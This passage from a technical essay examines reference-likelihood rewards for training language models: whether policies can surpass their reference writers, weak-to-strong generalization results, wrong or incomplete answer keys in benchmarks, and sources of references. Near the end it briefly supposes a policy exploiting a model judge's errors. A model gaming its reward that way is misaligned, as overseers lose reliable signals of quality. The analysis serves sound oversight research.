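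If leading specialists write the references, many of their remaining mistakes will be shared by their whole profession, and a vote cannot correct those. Removing scattered mistakes therefore helps least when the writers are already the best people available. Zhang and colleagues also state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Other ways past the writers

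*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls the removal of scattered mistakes skill denoising. It adds two other ways for a model to surpass its sources, skill selection and skill generalization, and tests all three with simulated writers. Each writer has some true and some false beliefs about a network of invented people and places, and writes paragraphs based on those beliefs. A language model learns from the paragraphs and then answers questions about the facts.

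In the denoising case, the writers' false beliefs were independent of one another. With 100 writers who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The right answer only had to be more common than any one wrong answer, so it did not need a majority.

Real people often share their misconceptions, so a vote may choose the wrong answer. Skill selection can still work if people write mostly about what they know. This drops the second assumption behind the ceiling, that every writer is equally likely to answer every question. Write $r_a(x)$ for the quality of writer $a$'s answers to question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ for the probability that an answer to $x$ comes from $a$. With two writers, $a$ and $b$, a model that imitates the mixture can beat both only if

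$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

This means writers must tend to answer the questions they know more about than the other writers do. If the heart specialist wrote all the answers about hearts and the brain specialist wrote all the answers about brains, a model could be right every time by imitating them. In the simulation, each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough writers, the model's accuracy was close to perfect.

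Selection is probably the most common way for a model to surpass its writers, because anyone who assembles references will try to find a suitable expert for each question. Su and colleagues used college questions from at least 48 subjects. A policy that learned all of these subjects well would beat any single expert on the whole set, even if it were no better than the lawyers at law. This kind of superiority is manageable for oversight because people can still check each answer by asking the right expert.

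In skill generalization, a model answers questions that no single writer can. For example, one writer might know where a person was born and another might know who is mayor of that town, but neither knows who is mayor of the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues gave a model 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, each of which at least one writer knew in full. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that combined two writers' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which names often appear together. Rewording the facts in the training data raised the model's score to 37%.

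When the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%. Each step was then a question that some writer could answer. This result is the most relevant one for reference-likelihood rewards, which train the text before the answer. But the training data already contained all the knowledge, in pieces. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover skill discovery, which would mean finding something that none of the sources contains.

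### What each reward favours

The ceiling assumes that training makes the policy match the writers' mixture. This is true of the log-probability reward but not of the probability reward. Write $b(a)$ for the share of writers who give answer $a$, and $q(a)$ for the probability that the policy gives it. The average probability reward is

$$\sum_a b(a)\,q(a).$$

Moving probability from any other answer to the writers' most common one always increases this sum. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the most common answer. If traces are left aside for the moment, the average log-probability reward is

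$$\sum_a b(a)\log q(a) = \sum_a b(a)\log b(a) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution is from the writers'. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy reproduces the mixture.

Most training sets have only one reference per question, and a policy that memorises it gets the highest possible reward under both the log-probability and the probability reward. The choice of reward matters for questions that the policy cannot yet tell apart. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) gives the example of a class of similar problems. The usual method gives the right answer, A, for 70% of them, but the other 30% have a subtle extra condition that makes the answer B. The log-probability reward leads the policy to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, while the probability reward leads it to answer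 A every time.

Fan also shows what the probability reward adds to a pure reward for good prediction. If the reference is $a^\star$, then

$$q(a^\star) = \frac{1}{2}\Big[2q(a^\star) - \sum_a q(a)^2\Big] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2.$$

The expression in brackets is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, and its optimum is also the writers' mixture. The remaining term is half the probability that two sampled answers agree. It doesn't depend on the reference, so it rewards the policy for consistency, whether or not its usual answer is right.

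This consistency can help or harm, depending on how the writers' mistakes are distributed. Suppose that in one case, 60% of writers give the right answer and the rest divide evenly among four wrong ones. In another, 60% share a misconception, 30% are right and 10% give some other wrong answer. The table shows how often the policy would be right in each case.

| Writers' answers | Sampling from the mixture | Always giving the most common answer |
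|---|---|---|
| 60% right, four wrong answers at 10% each | 60% | 100% |
| 60% share a misconception, 30% right, 10% another error | 30% | 0% |

The probability reward produces the results in the last column. The log-probability reward produces those in the middle column if people sample answers at a temperature of 1, and those in the last column if they lower the temperature to near zero. So the probability reward can make a policy better than the people who wrote its references, but it can also make it much worse than them.

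In the misconception case, both rewards score a policy that reliably gives the right answer lower than one that repeats the writers' errors. A policy that always gives the right answer earns an average probability reward of 0.30, while one that always repeats the misconception earns 0.60. Under the log-probability reward, a policy that gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and each of the two wrong answers 0.05 earns −2.13, while one that reproduces the writers' mixture of answers earns −0.90.

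With the log-probability reward, the policy can at least still produce the right answer. A policy that gives it 30% of the time has a 99.7% chance of producing it at least once in 16 attempts, but someone still has to recognise it.

The log-probability reward averages over traces, so it reaches its maximum only if the policy predicts the writers' mixture of answers after every trace. If the writers disagree, the reward therefore discourages traces that lead to a single answer. JEPO relaxes this requirement by averaging the probabilities over several traces before taking the logarithm. With enough traces, each one can lead to a single answer, as long as the answers appear in the same proportions as the writers'.

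This account fits the finding by Kwiatkowski and colleagues that the log-probability reward does worse on short answers only when the model samples them. The gap was widest for their Llama model on DeepScaleR, where sampled accuracy was 18.0% with the log-probability reward and 28.5% with the probability reward. DeepScaleR's answer keys did not come from people who disagreed with one another, but the same mathematics applies because the model was still uncertain about many problems.

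Fan measured how much a model loses its less common answers when trained with a verifier. This training has the same optimum as the probability reward. After 150 steps, a small Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. But its chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts, sampled at a lower temperature, stayed at 83.6%. On a harder set, this chance fell from 56.7% to 53.7%. The share of problems where the model found the right answer but more often gave a wrong one rose slightly, from 15.6% to 16.8%.

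These losses are small. As a remedy, Fan proposes training on the Brier score for about the first 80% of steps, then gradually restoring the consistency term. In a simulation, ordinary training eliminated the right answer in 21% of the problems where it had been less common than a wrong one, while the new method eliminated it in none.

### Learning less from surprising words

An optimum describes where training would end if it ran indefinitely with perfect data. Before then, the two rewards also differ in how much they make the policy learn from words it finds unlikely. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning on each token's log-probability with fine-tuning on its probability. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the strength of the training signal for that token is $1-p$ with log-probability and $p(1-p)$ with probability. At $p = 0.01$,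 the log-probability signal is therefore 100 times as strong.

In mathematics, where the models were already strong, the weaker signal from probabilities worked much better than log-probabilities. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% on five tests after training on probabilities and 22.7% after training on log-probabilities. Ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave 38.2%. Log-probabilities worked better on puzzles about words drawn in decorative lettering, where the models were very weak. In medicine, where the models had moderate ability, the two methods performed almost equally well.

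A strong model can therefore sometimes improve by learning little from the parts of a reference to which it assigns low probability. But it would assign a specialist's correction of a common mistake as low a probability as an arbitrary choice of wording, so it would learn little from either.

### New reasoning for the same answers

The second premise, that a model predicting the writers can perform only as well as they do, is plausible when the model copies everything they write. But with a reference-likelihood reward, the writers supply only the answers. The policy generates its own reasoning, and the reward can reinforce reasoning that none of the writers thought of.

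A reference may also contain an answer that its writer could not have found from the question alone. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes, ask for the factors of the product, and use the primes as the reference. The reference is certain to be correct, even if the writer has no practical way to factor the product. A policy trained on many such questions could become better at factoring than the person who wrote them. References supplied by later events, such as the outcome of an illness, have a similar advantage.

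Even if the writer could answer the question, the policy might find a quicker or more reliable method, which it could then apply to questions that nobody has answered. Those questions have no references, so nothing directly holds the policy to the writers' level. This is the best argument against the inheritance claim, because a limit on the answers in the training data need not limit the skills that the policy learns from them.

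How far a model can surpass the people who wrote its references depends first on what it can already write, because training can reinforce a useful trace only once the model has produced it. In Fan's experiment, the model failed 16.4% of problems in all 16 attempts, both before and after training. Fan argues that such problems need information from outside the model's own samples, for instance from a teacher or a search.

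A reference-likelihood reward has some advantage here over a verifier. The log-probability of the reference can differ between traces even if none of them leads to a right answer, so the policy may improve gradually. The reference term also gives the policy an answer it did not have, but not a method for finding it.

A more basic limit is that the policy can earn the reward either by solving the problem or by predicting what the writers would say. When the writers are right, both lead to the reference, so a new and better method can earn a high reward. But if most of the writers share a misconception, reasoning that predicts their belief earns more than reasoning that reaches the truth. The policy can therefore learn better ways to reach answers that people got right, but on questions they got wrong, it can improve only by generalizing from other questions, even though the reward favors the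 wrong answer.

Long references leave less room for new reasoning. A proof or a specialist's letter contains much of the writer's reasoning, and the reward scores every word. If the policy thinks of a better treatment than the specialist did, its reasoning is unlikely to make the specialist's paragraphs more probable. In the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the reasoning traces for long answers shrank to a few words, so the policy was doing little more than imitating the references.

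### Strong models with weak supervisors

Weak-to-strong generalization is the closest experimental comparison. Researchers train a strong model on the answers of a weaker one and test whether it becomes better than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

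$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

Using models from the GPT-4 family, Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Students recovered anywhere from almost none of the gap to more than 40% on chess puzzles, and usually about 10% when predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer.

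They also added a term to the training objective that favored the student's own confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *weak to strong generalization*, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

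The basic method resembles the log-probability reward with no trace and a single writer. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, it would imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap, which agrees with Proposition 1. The students did better because their training was short. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the gap recovered, but finding that moment requires correct answers. If reference-likelihood rewards behave the same way, longer training could make a policy reproduce more of its writers' mistakes.

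More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. But Burns and colleagues give two reasons why results may be worse when people are the supervisors. Future models may be very good at predicting human behaviour, which would make human mistakes easier to imitate than those of a small model. The strong models' pretraining text also included human-level work on these tasks, and skills beyond that level might be harder to bring out.

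Later theory has tried to explain when the student improves. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that earlier work gives the student: it can represent more than its teacher, its training discourages complex solutions more strongly, or training stops before it absorbs all the teacher's errors. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that in a simple type of network the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, in which case halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to about a quarter. They also find conditions in which the student does not improve.

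Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain why the accuracy of supervisors does not by itself determine whether a student can surpass them. A student inherits the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. Their theorems apply to linear learners, so they are only suggestive for language models. Still, a model trained on a great deal of human writing can probably represent common human misconceptions well, so it would be least likely to filter those out.

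*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that student models trained by weak supervisors still tend to do worse than those trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels can disrupt training when the test questions differ from the training data. It treats the central problem as identifying which of the weak supervisor's labels are right.

The highest recovery comes from an experiment in automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on a test of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours.

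The agents could submit predictions without limit and see how much of the gap they had recovered, a score that depends on the correct answers. People supervising a model more capable than themselves would not have this score. The methods also did not transfer reliably. Of the two that Wen and colleagues selected, one worked on both mathematics and programming, and the other failed on programming. When they tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise.

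It may also be hard to tell whether a student has surpassed its supervisors. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors and the student give exactly the same answers to every question, but training on a supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one and worse in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations, and any method that uses only such data will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A limited number of correct answers can show which situation holds, so people need some questions on which they have better evidence than the writers' own answers.

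## References that are incomplete, wrong or worse than the model's answer

A reference can be a poor target because it is only one of several good answers, is false, or is worse than what the policy could write. In each case, a better trace can receive a lower reward than a worse one.

### One good answer among several

Suppose the patient with the dizziness could switch to tablet A or tablet B, which would suit them equally well, and the specialist's reply names A. One trace works through the patient's history and settles on B, which leaves A with a probability of 0.05. Another trace ignores the history and settles on A because doctors often prescribe it, which gives A a probability of 0.60. The trace that ignores the history gets 12 times the probability reward of the trace that uses it.

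Answer keys leave out valid answers even in mathematics. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined problems paired with answers that earlier researchers had marked wrong. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to look for every correct answer to each problem, and they found that the key was incomplete for 9.0% of the problems.

The harm depends on how the specialists writing the references choose between the two tablets. If they choose more or less at random, their choices favour neither tablet in the long run and mainly make the reward noisier. If they all follow the same habit, the policy learns that habit as if it were medically justified.

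The limited evidence available suggests that collecting several references for each question brings a small benefit. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to VeriFree's references helped only slightly, but those references were under seven tokens long, which left few alternatives to add. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a reward that depends partly on the important words a response shares with its references. Using one reference instead of several lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's average score only from 31.1 to 30.7. But a language model wrote those references, and they may have differed less than answers from several specialists would.

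Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, keep the single reference and add a bonus for answers that differ from it a little. Write $r(y)$ for the mean token probability of an answer after the trace, which is the score that RLPR uses. If $y$ is the policy's own answer and $y^\star$ is the reference, the gap between them is

$$\Delta = \max\big(r(y^\star) - r(y),\, 0\big),$$

and the reward is

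$$R = (1-\beta)\,r(y^\star) + \beta\,\Delta\,\mathbf{1}\{\Delta \le r(y^\star)/\gamma\}.$$

By default, $\beta$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 10. The policy therefore gets a bonus if its answer is somewhat less probable than the reference, but not if the gap exceeds a tenth of the reference's score. The idea is that two answers probably mean the same thing if the same trace makes them almost equally probable.

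For example, if the reference scores 0.80 and the policy's answer scores 0.74, the gap of 0.06 is within the limit of 0.08, so the bonus is 0.0006. The bonus is at most about a thousandth of the reward. It can affect training only when the traces for a question have nearly equal rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies small differences.

DARL also gives no credit for a different solution, although it tolerates different wording. In the case of the patient's second tablet, the policy's own answer is far more probable than the reference after the careful trace, so the gap is zero and there is no bonus. The bonus also doesn't depend on what an answer means. If a trace leaves the reference with a probability of 0.48 and a wrong answer with 0.45, the wrong answer gets the bonus.

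Huang and colleagues trained DARL on the same 77,000 questions as RLPR. With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3 on six reasoning tests, compared with 50.0 for RLPR. On seven tests of logic, programming and writing, DARL averaged 46.5, compared with 37.0 for RLPR. The DARL policy also assigned higher probability to reworded versions of the references than the RLPR policy did, as intended.

Much of the larger gain seems to come from something other than the bonus. With the bonus switched off, Huang and colleagues' method averaged 59.2 on three of the seven tests. The full method averaged 62.6 on them, and RLPR averaged 52.8 in the main comparison. About two-thirds of the improvement over RLPR on these tests therefore remained without the bonus. The exception was writing, where RLPR and the run without the bonus both scored 67.5 and the full method scored 70.9. One would also expect tolerance of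 different wording to help most in writing, although a judge model gave the scores.

### When the reference is false

A false reference causes a more direct conflict, because sound reasoning makes it less probable. Suppose sound reasoning usually leaves the model confident in the right answer, while muddled reasoning leaves several answers open. The table gives the probability of the reference after each kind of reasoning, using made-up numbers.

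| | Right reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Muddled reasoning | 0.40 | 0.20 |

On a question with a wrong reference, the muddled trace always earns more. Whether muddled reasoning pays as a general habit depends on how many references are wrong. Let $g$ be the sound trace's lead when the reference is right and $\ell$ its shortfall when the reference is wrong. The two habits earn the same on average when the share of wrong references is

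$$e^\star = \frac{g}{g + \ell}.$$

| Reward | Lead $g$ | Shortfall $\ell$ | Break-even share of wrong references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.865 | 2.303 | 27% |
| Probability | 0.55 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Either, rescaled to equal spread in each group | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The log-probability reward reaches its break-even point first because it depends on ratios. A wrong reference is ten times as probable after muddled reasoning as after sound reasoning, while a right one is only 2.4 times as probable after sound reasoning as after muddled reasoning. The difference between 0.02 and 0.20 hardly affects the probability reward. Rescaling gives every question the same weight, so with two traces per group the result depends on whether most references are right.

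Other numbers would change the break-even points, but the log-probability reward would still tolerate fewer wrong references as the policy improves, because a better policy gives false answers lower probability. If sound reasoning gives wrong references a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.02, the log-probability reward breaks even at 16%, while the probability reward moves only from 75% to 74%. The same set of references can therefore become more harmful as the policy gets better, which is a problem for extending oversight to tasks without verifiers.

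The reference term adds to the difference. After a sound trace, it pushes the policy towards the wrong answer at full weight under the log-probability reward, but at a weight of 0.02 under the probability reward.

### How many references are wrong

Recent audits suggest that error rates of 10% to 60% are realistic for difficult material. Gupta and Joshi cite the wrong solutions in HumanEval and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions with a label for each step.

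The best-known audits concern Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for literature research, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a team of experts. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that 29% (±3.7 points) of these questions had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes the errors partly to the original checks, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

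Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists assessed each question, several models attempted it eight times, and an internal team of experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team corrected another 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

Some of the 73% needed repairs only to the question's wording or worked solution, so not all of their answers were wrong. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, the reviewers marked 36.8% of the mathematics answers and 38.2% of those in biology and medicine as invalid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide about most answers.

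One question concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and another decides which tokens to accept. It asked how often tokens would be accepted if both were the same model. The reference answer gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that small differences in hardware calculations might change the probabilities. But the question was about the algorithm, under which identical models always agree, so the right answer was exactly 1. A policy that reasoned correctly would have assigned the reference a low probability.

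The worked solutions were worse than the answers. For the same questions, 65.9% of the solutions in mathematics and 70.3% in chemistry were invalid. If the reference is long, such as an expert's full solution, a reward that scores every token also rewards traces that predict its faulty steps.

Correcting the exam raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 14.4% to 52.5% on questions where the reviewers had changed the problem or answer, and other models gained 30 to 40 points. These gains probably overstate how often the models had already been right, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair the faulty questions. Some of the gain also comes from clearer questions.

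More careful writing doesn't remove the problem. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the questions in FrontierMath, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced in June 2026 that 42% of the problems had contained errors. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction to a public problem whose statement was not what its authors had intended. Several models had correctly answered the problem as it was written.

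The training set of BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, is no better than these test sets. Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 600 training examples, with one author correcting each query and another verifying the correction, and had to change 372 of them (62%). Other ordinary training data may contain fewer errors than these test sets, which people make deliberately hard.

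### What wrong labels do to training

Studies of wrong labels in training with verifiers seem to reach conflicting conclusions. Zhu and Kang find no safe level of error, but in other experiments, models learned well with 40% of their rewards reversed.

Earlier work had reported that a model could learn almost as well from wholly wrong labels as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the labels treated as wrong were correct, because the answer key had omitted a valid answer or a checker had failed to recognise one. They removed these, leaving 12,769 mathematics problems, each labelled with a wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then trained the same model on these problems, using a verifier that rewarded answers matching the wrong labels.

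Training on wrong labels gave lower accuracy than training on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 8.5 to 10.0 points on two other groups of competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When right and wrong labels were mixed, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. The 1.5-point drop could easily be chance on its own, but the steady increase makes it unlikely that any share of wrong labels is harmless.

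The same pattern appeared with human errors. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 database examples, once in their original form and once corrected. Training on the originals made the models 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on a separately corrected test.

The evidence for tolerance comes mainly from the Qwen experiment described earlier, and other results that Gupta and Joshi review show the limits of that tolerance. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. In a programming experiment, reversing the rewards for up to 15% of groups of attempts lowered performance by less than 2 points, but reversing them for just 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

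Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why random errors can do so little harm. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplified model of group-relative training, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $J$ is one minus the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and a smaller $J$ only makes this take longer. If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs.

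Randomly reversing 40% of rewards gives a $J$ of 0.2, so learning should continue slowly. At 50%, $J$ is zero, and the study of reversed rewards found that learning stopped.

When a reference is wrong, the right answer to its question never earns a reward and one particular wrong answer always does, so $J$ is negative throughout training and averaging over more attempts cannot remove the error. Any improvement has to come from other questions. If the wrong references have nothing in common, their effects partly cancel out and the policy can still learn a sound method from the correct ones, but if they all reflect the same mistake, training consistently reinforces it.

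The labels in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment were consistent in this way because they were mistakes the model already tended to make. The policy matched them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its answers also became less varied and its responses shorter. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sets of findings by also distinguishing random reversals from labels that follow the model's own errors. This distinction also explains why a method that corrects for random errors failed in Zhu and Kang's tests even with the true error rate.

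The measured losses are closer than the conclusions suggest. MATH-500 scores were 3.8 points lower with 40% of rewards reversed and a little over 3 points lower with 50% of labels wrong, though the models and training methods differed. At these rates, the type of error may affect the remedy more than the size of the loss. In theory, longer training can make up for random errors, but someone has to find and correct the systematic ones.

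Random labels still harm a model when the data contains no correct ones. Zhu and Kang also trained a model with a random number as the label for every problem, and its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the initial model.

How much wrong labels harm training depends on the model as well as the error. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to 90% of the labels in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Llama models in mathematics and Qwen models on graph puzzles got worse once half the labels were wrong. Qwen models were more robust in mathematics and science, where they had seen much more relevant text in pretraining. A model that already knows most of a subject may need only a weak reminder, which would make its training data look more reliable than it is.

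### Whether the findings carry over to likelihood rewards

All of these experiments used verifiers or similar pass-or-fail checks. Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains a policy on deliberately corrupted references with a reference-likelihood reward, and Gupta and Joshi mention none in their synthesis.

For short answers, the results should carry over fairly well to the probability reward, because it has the same expected value as an exact-match verifier. The log-probability reward may be more vulnerable because of how it treats wrong labels that the policy never produces as answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these labels inactive, and calls wrong labels that the policy sometimes produces active. With a verifier, an inactive label gives every attempt a reward of zero, so it wastes the question but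 doesn't teach the policy the wrong answer.

The log-probability reward has no such filter. A false reference might have a probability of one in a million after a sound trace and one in a thousand after a confused one. The policy would almost never write it in either case, so a verifier would almost never reward it, but the log-probability reward is 6.9 nats higher for the confused trace.

Even inactive labels reduce performance when training with a verifier. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems, and its average score on six tests fell from 44.5 with 10% inactive labels to 36.1 with 50%. A likelihood reward could do worse if it makes some of these wasted questions misleading. Training on the same corrupted references with a verifier and with both likelihood rewards would test this.

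### When the policy could write a better answer

A reference can be correct and still be a poor target. Suppose the specialist is in a hurry and writes a correct 40-token reply telling the patient not to stop the tablet and to book an appointment. One trace plans a brief reply like this one. Another plans a fuller answer that also asks about falls and other medicines and explains when to seek urgent help. If the first trace gives each token of the specialist's reply a typical probability of 0.50 and the second gives it 0.45, the log-probability reward is 4.2 higher for the brief plan, even though the fuller answer would serve most patients better.

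This reference would pass an audit for errors. If the other specialists were also in a hurry, their replies would fall short in similar ways, so these shortfalls would not average out. The theorems on surpassing writers don't remove this difficulty, because lowering the temperature can filter out scattered mistakes but cannot add advice that hardly anyone wrote.

In medicine, models may already write better answers than doctors do. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a test released in 2026, covers consultations, clinical documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 did better on it than physicians with unlimited time and web access. Replies that doctors write during ordinary work, with less time, would presumably be even worse than the model's.

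The comparison is still limited evidence about references, because GPT-5.4 also graded the answers and a model may favour answers that resemble its own, even though doctors contributed to the scoring criteria. The test does deduct points from long responses to correct for a common bias towards length. The physician's answer may still have been better on many questions even though the model's average was higher, so the result doesn't show that a trainer should discard all references by doctors.

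Human references can still be better than a small model's answers. Even the best of RARO's poetry models usually lost to the published poems. The same references can therefore be good targets for one model but hold back a stronger one, so their quality has to be judged relative to the model being trained.

### How a trainer could notice

You can't tell from the reward that the references have become a problem. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the reward was far higher with wrong labels than with right ones. Rahman and colleagues found that their Llama models' rewards rose similarly whatever share of the labels was wrong, which suggests the models were memorising the errors.

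Disagreement between the policy and the reference is more informative. Suppose all eight traces for a question lead to answer B with a probability of about 0.95, while the reference answer, A, gets 0.02. The reference may be wrong, both answers may be right, or the policy may be confidently mistaken. The probabilities are the same in all three cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the cases. A trainer can use them to find questions to check, but needs something other than the policy and the reference to determine which case applies.

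Yang and colleagues try to automate this decision by replacing a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent during training and has stayed the most common. With 50% inactive wrong labels, the average score across six tests rose from 36.1 to 44.9. The method works because training on correct labels also improves the policy on mislabelled questions, at least early on. But the theory assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong label. If the policy's most common answer is a widespread misconception, the method could replace a specialist's correct reference with it.

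The recent audits left people to decide which answers were wrong. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the exam, which could help to choose questions for review, but experts decided which answers to change. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the expert-written problems. Epoch AI planned a thorough human review before it released corrected scores.

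Mathematicians can usually settle such a dispute by working through the argument. It is harder to show that one correct reply to a patient is worse than another. A trainer could show doctors the reference and the policy's answer side by side, without saying which is which, and ask which they would rather a patient received. If the policy's answer won 120 of 200 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be roughly 53% to 67%, which is good evidence that the references are, on the whole, worse than the policy's answers.

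This takes far less expert time than writing new references, and a person can often recognise a better answer without being able to write it. But if the policy's advice depends on knowledge the doctors lack, they may prefer the familiar reply. A model judge could make more comparisons, but it might make errors that the policy can exploit, which the likelihood reward was meant to avoid. Later events could sometimes show which answer was better, for example if patients who followed one kind of advice had fewer falls.

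Such a test also gives little information about any particular reference. If a policy wins 60% of comparisons, the references that beat it in the other 40% may contain the knowledge it lacks. To keep those references and drop the others, the trainer would need a judgment on each question, which would remove most of the advantage of using references without a judge.

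## Where references come from and which tasks have none

Researchers disagree about how easy it is to find better references to replace poor ones. Cai and colleagues say expert demonstrations are abundant in many fields that lack verifiers, and give highly upvoted Stack Exchange answers as an example. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) say expert-written references are costly and often unavailable for realistic open-ended tasks.

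Both descriptions fit the tasks they were written for. Cai and colleagues start from answers that people have already written and use whatever questions come with them. Fu and colleagues start from questions, and trained a model on 2,000 requests that had no expert-written answers, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Stack Exchange contains both answered questions and unanswered ones, including the 500 in UQ.

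Benchmarks exist for open-ended tasks, but they come with no official training data, so Cai and colleagues put together their own set of poems.

References come from four main sources, which differ on the four properties that a signal needs to extend oversight.

| Source | Coverage | Validity | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing text | Questions people have already answered in writing | Varies widely | Good, unless the model has read the text | Limited by the writers |
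| Commissioned answers | Questions an expert can answer, at a price | Depends on the expert and the time allowed | Good | Limited by the experts |
| Later events | Predictions | Good on average, noisy for one question | Good | Not limited by any writer |
| Model-written answers | Almost any question | Depends on the model | Poor if the policy writes them | Limited by the model |

### Text that already exists

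Existing text costs very little, but it only covers what people choose to write about in public. Programmers post solutions to each other's problems online, while doctors usually answer patients' questions about medication in private. Upvotes are a weak test of whether an answer is valid, because they measure what readers liked.

Old text poses a further problem for likelihood rewards because the policy may have read it during pretraining. If the policy already gives a memorised reference a probability of 0.98 with no trace, even a perfect trace can raise the log-probability by only 0.02. The reward then hardly distinguishes good reasoning from bad. Gurung and Lapata used recent novels for this reason, but a trainer who does the same gives up most of the supply of references. Recent text may also come from a language model rather than a person.

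### Answers commissioned from experts

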